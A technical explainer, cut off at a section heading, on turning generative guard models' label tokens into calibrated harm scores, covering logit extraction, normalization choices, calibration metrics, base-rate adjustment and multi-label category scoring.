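# Extracting confidence scores from generative guard models

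## What a guard model outputs and what a harm score should mean

A guard model is a language model that checks user messages and a chatbot's draft replies against a safety policy, then writes a short label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Older moderation tools, such as Google's Perspective API, return a probability for each kind of harm. Because a generative guard returns only a label, anyone who wants a number to set a threshold or sort cases for human review has to extract one, and there are several ways to do this.

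Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for guard models. Its input is a single text containing an instruction, a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and a note on the format of the answer. The instruction specifies whether to classify the user's message or the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The correct output is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe" for the reply, followed on a second line by "O3", the code for criminal planning.

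### From logits to a verdict

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that may be a whole word or a piece of one. In Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are one token each. Before writing a token the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw number that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

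Suppose the logit of "safe" is 4, the logit of "unsafe" is 1, and all the others are too low to matter. Then "safe" gets a probability of about 0.95 and "unsafe" about 0.05. Logits of 14 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because only the gap between them matters. Under greedy decoding, the usual setting for guards, the model writes the most probable token, here "safe". It would write the same word if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49.

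An operator needs that lost difference. With two labels, a greedy verdict amounts to a threshold fixed at 0.5, which is right only if a missed harm is exactly as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, flagging is the better choice whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm, so the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. A review team that can read only 200 messages a day also needs a way to choose which 200, and identical "unsafe" labels don't rank them. Verdicts are also hard to combine. If one guard outputs "safe" and another "unsafe", the result is a tie, whereas scores of 0.45 and 0.97 average to 0.71, which the operator can act on if the two scales mean the same thing.

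### Harm score and verdict confidence

"Confidence" can mean two different numbers. The harm score is the probability that the content is harmful, while the verdict confidence is the probability of whichever verdict the guard gave. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items, records the harm score as the probability p of the "flag" answer and the verdict confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p. Converting verdict confidence to a harm score requires knowing the verdict. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a guard for Taiwanese usage, takes the probability of the token that the model wrote and uses it as the harm score if the token is "unsafe", or subtracts it from 1 if the token is "safe".

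Skipping that step reverses the meaning. Suppose the guard writes "safe" with a probability of 0.95, which is a harm score of 0.05. An engineer who stores the 0.95 as the harm score and blocks everything above 0.9 will block this harmless message but let through a message that the guard called "unsafe" with a probability of 0.6. With two labels, the verdict confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so a column of "harm scores" with nothing under 0.5 almost certainly contains verdict confidences instead.

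The harm score is useful for setting thresholds and finding the worst content, while verdict confidence is useful for finding the guard's likely mistakes. Confidence is lowest at a harm score of 0.5, where the guard was equally likely to give either verdict.

### Harmful according to whom, and where

The phrase "the probability that this is harmful" is incomplete without a policy, because the rules in the guard's prompt define what counts as harm. It also needs to specify which people's judgment the score is meant to predict.

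Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labeled 13,997 prompts and replies for Llama Guard. For *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) instead collected seven or eight ratings per text from more than 1,500 Polish volunteers. Their small classifiers output scores directly and are not generative, but they show how training labels affect what a score means. The training target was the share of raters who saw harm, so a text that 66% of them called hateful has a target of 0.66. A score of 0.66 from such a model estimates the share of readers who would see harm, while the same score from a model trained on yes-or-no labels estimates the probability that the official label is "harmful". The correct label may also depend on location. Chu and colleagues point out that it may differ between Taiwan and Singapore for prompts about same-sex marriage, although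 both places use Mandarin.

A middling score can therefore occur because people disagree or because the model doesn't know something, such as what a slang term means. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the standard metrics treat these two kinds of uncertainty alike, although more training data can reduce only the second.

The last missing piece, and the easiest to overlook, is the share of traffic that is harmful. Just under half of the prompts in Llama Guard's labeled data were unsafe. Hu's benchmark is half harmful by design. In the data Chu and colleagues assembled to resemble real use, the harmful share was about 7%.

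A guard's scores can be exactly right on a test set and too high on traffic with a smaller share of harmful messages. For example, in a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, 40 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones might score 0.8. That score is correct, because 80% of those 50 messages are harmful. In traffic that is 5% harmful, there are 19,000 harmless messages for every 1,000 harmful ones. If the guard treats each kind as before, 40 harmful messages and 190 harmless ones will score 0.8, so only about 17% of the messages with that score will be harmful.

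The calculation is shorter in odds. A score of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Multiply by the new base odds, 0.05/0.95, and the result is 0.21, which as a probability is 0.21/1.21, or 0.17. When the original mix was not half and half, one also divides by its base odds. With π₀ as the old share of harmful content and π as the new one:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

This adjustment is Bayes' rule. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use it for medical scores, which often come from data with far more sick people than a clinic sees. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible rule for one mix of classes, calibrated on that mix, is no longer calibrated on another. The adjustment also moves the sensible threshold. When 5% of messages are harmful,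 a message has an even chance of being harmful only when its original score reaches 0.95.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless messages change, while the messages of each kind still look like those in the test set. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. The assumption probably fails for guards. Safety test sets often contain harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Ordinary traffic has fewer of those, so fewer harmless messages would reach 0.8, and the true figure would be above 0.17. Unfamiliar slang or a new language could lower it. The formula gives a first estimate, which one can check by labeling a sample of one's own traffic.

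When harmful prompts are rare, as in real traffic, most of a guard's flags can be wrong. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guards on 3,000 unfiltered prompts from Polish users and had people check whatever the guards flagged. Only 13.6% of the flags from Llama Guard 3 8B, a later model in Meta's series, were correct under that guard's own policy. They attribute this to miscalibration on Polish text, and the guard's false-alarm rate was high, at 9.3%. But much of the problem is that few of the prompts were harmful. On a test set that was half harmful, a guard with the same false-alarm rate that caught 80% of harmful content would be right in about 90% of its flags.

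A threshold can also be useless if it is tuned on an extreme mix of safe and harmful texts. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tuned the thresholds of another Polish classifier on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts concern crime. With those thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

### Calibration and ranking

A harm score is calibrated if it matches how often items with that score are harmful, so about 80% of items scored 0.8 should be harmful. It ranks well if harmful items score higher than harmless ones, regardless of the exact scores. A score can have either property without the other.

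A harm score can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. This happens if 5% of traffic is harmful and a guard scores every message 0.05. Flores and colleagues mention the equivalent case of a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average every day. A score can also rank messages perfectly but be badly calibrated, as when a guard gives every harmful message 0.99 and every harmless one 0.97.

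In practice, a better-calibrated model can still be worse at ranking. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared their own guard with Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of guards. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful content, but its average calibration error was 0.138 against 0.088 for theirs. Among the general-purpose models that Hu tested as moderators, OLMo-2-7B had a lower calibration error than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168). But when Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts for human review, the error rate on the rest fell by half for Gemma and by less than a quarter for OLMo.

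Calibration and ranking also require different fixes. In Hu's tests, temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number, reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change the order of the items. Fixing a bad ranking requires a different score or a different model.

### The metrics

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. One sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

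ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of verdicts in bin m and N is the total number of verdicts. With 100 verdicts in three bins, the sum might look like this:

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
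| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.10. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, which is overconfidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing guards usually err in this direction.

ECE depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Some researchers also replace the mean confidence in each bin with the bin's midpoint, as in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), and that change alone would lower the result in the table above to 0.085. Giving every verdict a confidence equal to the overall accuracy produces an ECE of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, but a constant score can't help identify which verdicts are wrong.

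ECE can also mislead for guard models because most studies compute it on verdict confidence, not on the harm score. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.9, "unsafe" verdicts are right 80% of the time and an equal number of "safe" verdicts are always right. Overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero, yet only 80% of the items with a harm score of 0.9 are harmful. Splitting the results by class reveals such errors. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B had a pooled ECE of 0.368, with 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones.

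Two other measures don't use bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the harm score and the truth, with harmful counted as 1 and harmless as 0. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the score gave to the true answer. NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For a harmful message, lowering the harm score from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the NLL penalty from 0.69 to 4.6 and the Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.98. Both measures depend on ranking as well as calibration, so neither separates the two.

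Papers on guard models mostly measure how well scores rank harmful content with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and the curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the dataset, so AUPRC values are not comparable between datasets where that share differs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not depend on the share of harmful items.

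AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how well a guard's confidence ranks its errors below its correct verdicts. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident verdict, the two most confident, and so on through the full set. With four verdicts and one error, the AURC is 0.06 if the error is the least confident verdict and 0.52 if it is the most confident. A less accurate guard tends to have a higher AURC even when it ranks its errors equally well, so any comparison of AURC should also report accuracy.

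Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the metric closest to how an operator thinks. It is the share of harmful messages the guard catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of harmless ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for hidden malicious instructions, found that several detectors with strong AUROC and AUPRC were much less useful when few false alarms were allowed, which illustrates why those two metrics are not enough.

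## Reading the probability of the unsafe label token

The most direct harm score comes from the probabilities that a guard computes just before it generates its verdict. Reading them takes almost no extra compute, because the guard has to calculate them anyway. The operator only needs access to them, which usually means hosting the model.

Users have largely had to work out the details on their own. Meta explains the method in one sentence in the model card for the first Llama Guard. The developers turn the probability of the first token into an "unsafe" probability, to which users can apply a threshold. On the model's discussion page, ctdfuji asked for sample code in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*. Other users supplied some, including one version with a serious bug that produces no error message.

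### From the prompt to two logits

The extraction has five steps:

1. Build the prompt. The chat template, which is the guard's fixed markup and instructions, wraps the policy and the message into one text that ends where the guard's answer should begin.
2. Run one forward pass, a single computation from text to logits. The result is a table with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row holds the logits for whatever token comes next.
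3. Find the row that predicts the verdict, normally the last one.
4. Take the logits of the two label tokens from that row.
5. Normalize them to a number between 0 and 1.

Llama Guard 3 starts its answer with line breaks, so the last row gives the verdict's probabilities only if those line breaks are added to the end of the prompt, as LuisVasquezBSC does in *Tutorial*. With this code, a harmless exchange about killing a process in Linux gets an "unsafe" probability of 0.00004. The code gives a probability for "unsafe" even when the guard outputs "safe", whereas a commonly recommended helper function returns probabilities only for tokens the model generated.

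A bug in the discussion thread makes the code read the probability of the wrong token. Every token has an ID number, and one user's output showed that the ID for "unsafe" was 39257. A later reply looks up 39527, with two digits swapped. The code still runs, but it prints the probability of an unrelated token, which will be close to zero for nearly any message, so even harmful messages look harmless. Looking up the ID from the word itself avoids this error, and testing one obviously harmful message and one obviously harmless one would reveal it.

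### Why two labels give a sigmoid

Call the two logits z_unsafe and z_safe, and let Z be the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The softmax gives

p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / Z and p_safe = exp(z_safe) / Z

Two-label normalization rescales these two probabilities so that they sum to 1. Z cancels:

h = p_unsafe / (p_unsafe + p_safe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) leaves

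h = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The harm score therefore depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, so a threshold t on the score is the same as a threshold of log(t / (1 − t)) on the gap. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold of 1/11 becomes a gap of −2.3.

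The gap is worth saving along with the score, because scores lose precision near 0 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, gaps of 20 and 30 both give a score of exactly 1, so two messages with those gaps can't be ranked by score. Meta's sample code loads Llama Guard in bfloat16, a much coarser 16-bit format. If the softmax also runs in bfloat16, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Converting the logits to 32 bits before the softmax avoids that rounding, but it can't restore precision the logits never had. A bfloat16 logit between 16 and 32 is always a multiple of 0.125, and one such step moves a score near 0.5 by about 0.03. Ties and clumps in the scores may therefore come from rounding rather than from the messages.

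### The probability on other tokens

Some of the probability usually goes to tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe", and published methods differ in how they treat it. For example, a guard might assign 0.30 to "unsafe", 0.45 to "safe", and 0.25 to all other tokens combined.

| Method | Calculation | Harm score | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vocabulary probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | pass | pass |
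| Two-label normalization | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) | 0.40 | flag | pass |
| Written token, subtracted from 1 if "safe" | 1 − 0.45 | 0.55 | flag | flag |

LuisVasquezBSC's code returns the full-vocabulary probability. Meta's one sentence is compatible with that method but does not specify the normalization. Liu and colleagues use two-label normalization for all the guards they tested. Chu and colleagues use the last method in the table, which would flag this message at a threshold of 0.5 even though the guard labels it "safe".

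The methods differ in how they treat the remaining probability, which falls on neither label. The full-vocabulary probability in effect counts it as harmless. Two-label normalization divides it between the labels in proportion to their existing probabilities. Subtracting from 1 assigns all of it to the label the guard did not write, which can rank messages in the wrong order. For example, if a message has a probability of 0.38 on "unsafe" and 0.37 on "safe", the guard writes "unsafe" and the harm score is 0.38. If the two probabilities are swapped, the guard writes "safe" and the harm score rises to 0.62, even though "unsafe" is now slightly less likely.

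The three scores are close when the remainder is small. If r is the probability on all other tokens, the two-label score is at least the full-vocabulary probability and exceeds it by at most r. When the verdict is "safe", the subtraction method gives exactly the full-vocabulary probability plus r. In the thread that ctdfuji opened, the first Llama Guard wrote "safe" with a probability of 0.9998 for the Linux exchange, so all three scores agree to within 0.0002. For a reply advising an unhappy user to "go to a bar and get wasted", it wrote "unsafe" with a probability of 0.9747, so all three scores lie between 0.9747 and 1. A remainder as large as 0.25 is more likely from a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard, since it may begin with an explanation or a refusal.

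Two-label normalization is the sensible default, but it produces a plausible score even when both labels are very unlikely. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.0002 and "safe" 0.0001, the score is 0.67, although the model was almost certain to generate a different token. Reading the probabilities at the wrong token position can cause this. The full-vocabulary probability of "unsafe" would be 0.0002, which is arguably worse because it looks like a confident "safe". An operator can catch both errors by logging r, the total probability of all other tokens, next to the score and sending messages with a large r to a person.

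### Several spellings of one label

Part of the remainder may be the same answer in another form. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" can be separate tokens, as can versions with a space in front. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, add these together. Their guards, made at IBM, answer "Yes" if a risk is present and "No" if it is not. Among the k most probable tokens, with k set to 20, they collect those that contain "yes" and those that contain "no", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces:

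S_yes = Σ p(token), over top-k tokens containing "yes"

S_no = Σ p(token), over top-k tokens containing "no"

harm score = S_yes / (S_yes + S_no)

They describe the last step as a softmax over the logarithms of the two sums, which gives the same ratio. In the example above, if 0.15 of the remaining 0.25 were on other spellings of the unsafe label, the score would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.50. This is the fourth score from the same forward pass, and it is the best of the four for a guard that spreads probability over several spellings of a label.

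Matching on part of a word is risky, however, because many English words contain "no", including "not", "now", "none", "know", "cannot" and "unknown", while few contain "yes" ("yesterday" and "eyes" are two). Several of the words containing "no" could plausibly begin an answer to a question about harm, and the formula counts them as "No". Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.35 and "Unknown" 0.15. Exact matching gives 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. Matching on part of the word gives 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44, so the message drops below a threshold of 0.5 because the guard was unsure. Most such errors push the result toward "safe". Padhi and colleagues mention that k could grow to cover the whole vocabulary, which would bring in every such word, although most would have tiny probabilities.

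The sample code in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.1 2B* (2024) is stricter than the formula because it counts a token only if it equals "yes" or "no" after lowercasing and removing surrounding spaces. The code also treats logits as log-probabilities, which is harmless for a one-word answer because Z cancels in the ratio, as in the derivation of the sigmoid. It adds up matches from every position in the answer except the last, so if the answer is one word followed by an end marker, it counts only the verdict. Anyone adapting the code for longer answers could also count matches unrelated to the verdict, and Z would no longer cancel because it differs between positions.

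### When only a few probabilities are available

Hosted models often limit access to token probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of guards that outsiders can only query, leaves some methods out of its calibration results because standard APIs generally don't give token probabilities for arbitrary candidate answers. A service that does return log-probabilities may return them for only the few most probable tokens, which may not include both labels.

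If a label is missing from the returned tokens, its probability is at most that of the lowest token returned. Suppose the service returns five tokens, with "unsafe" at 0.97 and the fifth at 0.002, and "safe" is not among them. Then "safe" has a probability of at most 0.002, and the two-label score is at least 0.97 / 0.972, or 0.998. This is precise enough to apply a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, but not to rank the most confident cases, since every message of this kind scores between 0.998 and 1. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale when "unsafe" is missing. It matters to an operator who wants to flag only the most extreme 0.1% of traffic, or to search the apparently safe messages for the least safe ones.

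IBM Research's sample code starts both sums at 10⁻⁵⁰, so a label missing from the top 20 tokens makes the score effectively 0 or 1. A score of exactly 1 may therefore mean only that "no" was the twenty-first most likely token. Using the smallest listed probability for the missing label gives a more cautious score, which can be flagged in the log as a bound.

If the service returns a probability only for the token that the model wrote, subtracting from 1 is the only method left. This method needs the least access, but that is a poor reason to use it when the service also returns probabilities for other tokens.

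Some services return no token probabilities. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation APIs from their tests because the APIs' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. *CorrectGuard* tries to work around the problem by having a second model estimate whether the guard's verdict is correct. Its best combination had an average ECE of 0.206 over 13 held-out datasets, so its estimates differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

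### Software that drops the score

Common software often discards the logits even when they are available. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, for example, is a library that gives many guards the same interface so that developers can swap one for another. Its shared output format, described on the *Types* page, has a score field, but this field is always empty for Llama Guard 3, according to Mozilla.ai's Llama Guard page. The library checks whether the generated text contains "unsafe", then records the category codes, the text and the token counts, but no probability. By default it loads the model locally, so the logits are in memory before the library discards them.

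The score is also empty for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page attributes this to the model emitting "a discrete verdict, not a calibrated probability", but the same is true of every generative guard, including Google's ShieldGemma, for which the same library does return a score. The *ShieldGemma* page explains that the library reads the "Yes" and "No" logits at the final position and applies a softmax to the pair. The *shield gemma* source code then compares the result with a threshold that the user can set. A stronger reason for leaving out the gpt-oss-safeguard score would be that the model reasons first, which changes what the probability of the final word means.

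A developer who replaces ShieldGemma with Llama Guard in this library therefore loses the adjustable threshold, although the method used for ShieldGemma would work for Llama Guard with little change.

IBM's more recent quick-start code, for Granite Guardian 3.3, has a similar gap. It requests the 20 most probable tokens at each position but never uses them. Instead, it extracts the text between the "score" tags and prints the word "yes" as the score. To get a number, a user has to find the position of that word inside the tags and apply the older version's calculation there.

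### How good the raw score is

A guard whose verdicts look useless can still produce useful scores, even if they are uncalibrated. Lek and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, half of them safe and half unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 0.26. Its AUPRC was 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for random scores. The guard scored most harmful replies higher than most harmless ones, but its scores were too low for a threshold of 0.5 to work well. A lower threshold would have made it fairly good on this data.

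Padhi and colleagues used the score to choose examples for human labeling, which requires only that it rank examples reasonably well. They ran an early version of their guard on 11,000 unlabeled exchanges and picked 1,000 with low verdict confidence, aiming for a mix of 400 "Yes" and 600 "No" verdicts. The guard had answered "Yes" for only 409 of the replies, so the score mainly affected which "No" verdicts they picked.

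Reading the score as a probability requires it to match how often the guard is right, and guards do worse on this test. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets with two-label normalization. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, but the guards were wrong far more often than that implies. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. The first Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts.

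The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data, and the mix of content probably explains much of the gap. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that readily answers "harmful" with high confidence will look well calibrated on it. About two-thirds of OpenAI's moderation set is harmless, so the same tendency produces confident mistakes there. The first Llama Guard shows the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's data and 68.1% on the all-harmful prompts of HarmBench, probably because it confidently labeled many of those prompts safe. A low ECE on a one-sided dataset is therefore weak evidence that the scores will be well calibrated on real traffic.

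All nine guards date from 2023 and 2024. Lek and colleagues measured newer guards in 2026, averaging over seven datasets. This selection from their results includes negative log-likelihood (NLL). A guard that always gave a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69.

| Guard | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 |
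| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 |

Newer guards are not better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, have a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024. Llama Guard 4's ECE is ordinary, but its NLL is more than twice what always predicting 0.5 would give, which means that it makes some mistakes with a confidence extremely close to 1. Such scores make it risky to combine guards by adding log-odds, because one confident mistake can outweigh several guards that are right.

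ECE values often differ between studies, even for the same guard on the same dataset. For Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation data, Liu and colleagues found 13.9% and Lek and colleagues 7.1%. For WildGuard on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies, they found 23.2% and 12.7%. Differences in the template, the normalization, the bins or the choice of examples could all contribute. Comparing guards within one study is safer than concluding from these numbers that calibration has improved since 2024. Some results are more consistent, such as the poor calibration of Llama Guard 3 8B on BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues found an ECE of 32.3% there and Lek and colleagues 26.6%, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports between 23% and 29% for several versions of Llama Guard 3, including ones retrained to be less sensitive to wording.

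A score read from one token can have a low ECE. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an image and text guard that writes only a label and whose raw harm score had an ECE of 4.3%. Rescaling with a single temperature lowered that to 1.5%. This is one guard, tested by its own developers, but it suggests that training and test data matter at least as much as the extraction method.

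### Scoring the whole text

Lek and colleagues have a more basic objection to the method. They argue that a guard that learns only to predict one verdict token can rely on shortcuts, such as a few alarming words, without accounting for the rest of the message. When they revealed prompts to several guards a piece at a time, the harm score often jumped from low to nearly 1 as soon as a phrase like "credit card details" appeared, whatever the context.

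They also attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, for 250 replies, and asked each guard to judge only the reply. The harm score should barely change between the two. It rose by an average of 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.29 for WildGuard, so a large part of their reply scores reflected the prompt. But the scores from ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which also come from a single label token, changed by only 0.01 and 0.02. Both guards use separate templates for prompts and replies. The fault therefore seems to come from how the guard is prompted, and a score read from a single label token can avoid it.

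Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, turns the question around. Ordinary guards estimate how probable the label is given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is given each label, then compares the two. Its score is a log-likelihood ratio:

s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

When the guard judges a reply, "text" is the reply and "context" is the user's prompt. When it judges a prompt, there is no other context. If s is positive, the label "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does.

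Turning s into a harm score takes Bayes' rule and an assumption about how common harmful content is. With equal priors, meaning that safe and unsafe are equally likely beforehand, the priors cancel:

P(unsafe | text, context) = p(text | context, unsafe) / [p(text | context, unsafe) + p(text | context, safe)] = σ(s)

This is again the sigmoid of a difference, but the difference is now computed from the words of the message rather than from one label token. When a share π of traffic is harmful, the usual base-rate adjustment adds log(π / (1 − π)) to s. Equal priors suit this guard because half of its 40,000 training examples were unsafe and training fitted σ(s) directly to their labels.

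LLaDA-Guard can't compute these likelihoods exactly, so it estimates them. It is a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To score a message, it hides 15% of the tokens at random and measures the probability it assigns to the original tokens, first given the label "unsafe" and then given "safe". It scales the result up to the length of the message and averages over three random selections of hidden tokens.

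For a message of 40 tokens, that means hiding six at a time. Suppose their log-probabilities add up to −9.0 under "unsafe" and −9.6 under "safe". The difference is 0.6, scaling by 40/6 makes it 4.0, and the harm score is σ(4.0), or 0.98. If another six tokens gave a difference of 0.3, the score would be 0.88. The scaling magnifies chance differences along with real ones, which helps explain why calibration improved in validation tests when Lek and colleagues averaged over more selections of tokens. They also estimate a lower bound on each log-likelihood, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on s.

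Using three selections for each of two labels requires six passes through the model, compared with one for an ordinary guard. This takes six times as much computation, but the passes can run in parallel, so the delay does not have to grow sixfold.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards compared, well below that of Qwen3Guard 8B. It is unclear how much of this comes from the scoring method. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the verdict token directly, average AUPRC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 and F1 from about 0.83 to 0.79, which supports their method for ranking and for verdicts. But they don't report ECE for this version, so the better calibration could come from the base model or the training data. The test also somewhat favors their method, because the training had focused on reconstructing text.

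Qwen3Guard is also a weak baseline for calibration. Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 0.0951 with a single pass, and on OpenAI's moderation data it was much better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard (0.071 against 0.160). On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard was better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard. The stronger argument for LLaDA-Guard's six passes is its NLL of 0.33, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. The lower NLL suggests fewer or milder confident mistakes, which reviewers would reach last in a queue sorted by confidence.

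## Scores when the guard has more than two labels

Many guards also output which rule the content breaks. Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" and then, on the next line, one or more category codes such as "S1,S3". An operator may want a different threshold for each category, such as 0.2 for possible self-harm and 0.9 for copyright violations. That requires a score for each category, but the probability of the token "unsafe" is a single score for the whole message.

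Category codes are harder to score than the verdict because each code's probability depends on what the guard has already written. The guard writes codes only after "unsafe", so a "safe" output has none to score. When the guard lists more than one code, the probability that "S3" comes second depends on which code came first.

### Conditional, joint and marginal probability

*Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three scores for a category c. The guard reads an input x and writes tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, with c at position j.

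conditional = P(tⱼ = c | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

joint = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tⱼ = c | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

marginal = Σ P(T | x), over all complete outputs T that contain c

The conditional probability is the chance that the guard writes the code at that point, given everything before it. The joint probability multiplies this by the chance that the guard wrote the preceding output. The marginal probability is the chance that the code appears anywhere in the output, regardless of which other codes appear.

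Suppose a guard writes "unsafe" with a probability of 0.8. The first code is then S1 with a probability of 0.6 or S3 with 0.4. After S1, the guard adds S3 with a probability of 0.45 and otherwise stops. After S3 it always stops. There are four possible outputs:

| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 − 0.8 | 0.200 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.264 |
| unsafe, S1, S3 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.216 |
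| unsafe, S3 | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.320 |

Greedy decoding outputs "unsafe, S1" and stops. S1 has a conditional probability of 0.6 and a joint probability of 0.48, while S3 gets no score because it is not in the output. Yet S3 is more likely than S1, with a marginal probability of 0.216 + 0.320 = 0.536 compared with 0.264 + 0.216 = 0.48. "Unsafe, S3" is also the most probable complete output, but greedy decoding misses it because S1 is more probable than S3 as the first code.

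If a guard has learned to list its codes in ascending order, S3 can come first only when S1 and S2 are absent, so the probability that S3 comes first understates how often it applies.

The conditional probability leaves out the chance that the message is harmful. If an operator adds "unsafe" to the end of the prompt to force a category, S1 can get 0.6 even when "unsafe" had a probability of only 0.05. A marginal can never exceed the probability of "unsafe", but the sum of the marginals can, because one message can break several rules. In the example they sum to 1.016, so their sum can't serve as an overall harm score.

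Codes that take several tokens cause another problem. Llama Guard writes "S1" as "S" followed by "1", and Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the last token as the conditional score. That works for the first code, where "S" is nearly certain. For a second code, the uncertainty is mostly in whether the guard writes a comma or stops. If S3 is the only plausible addition, the "3" has a probability near 1 after the comma and the "S", even if the guard had only a 45% chance of adding a second code.

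### Searching the possible outputs

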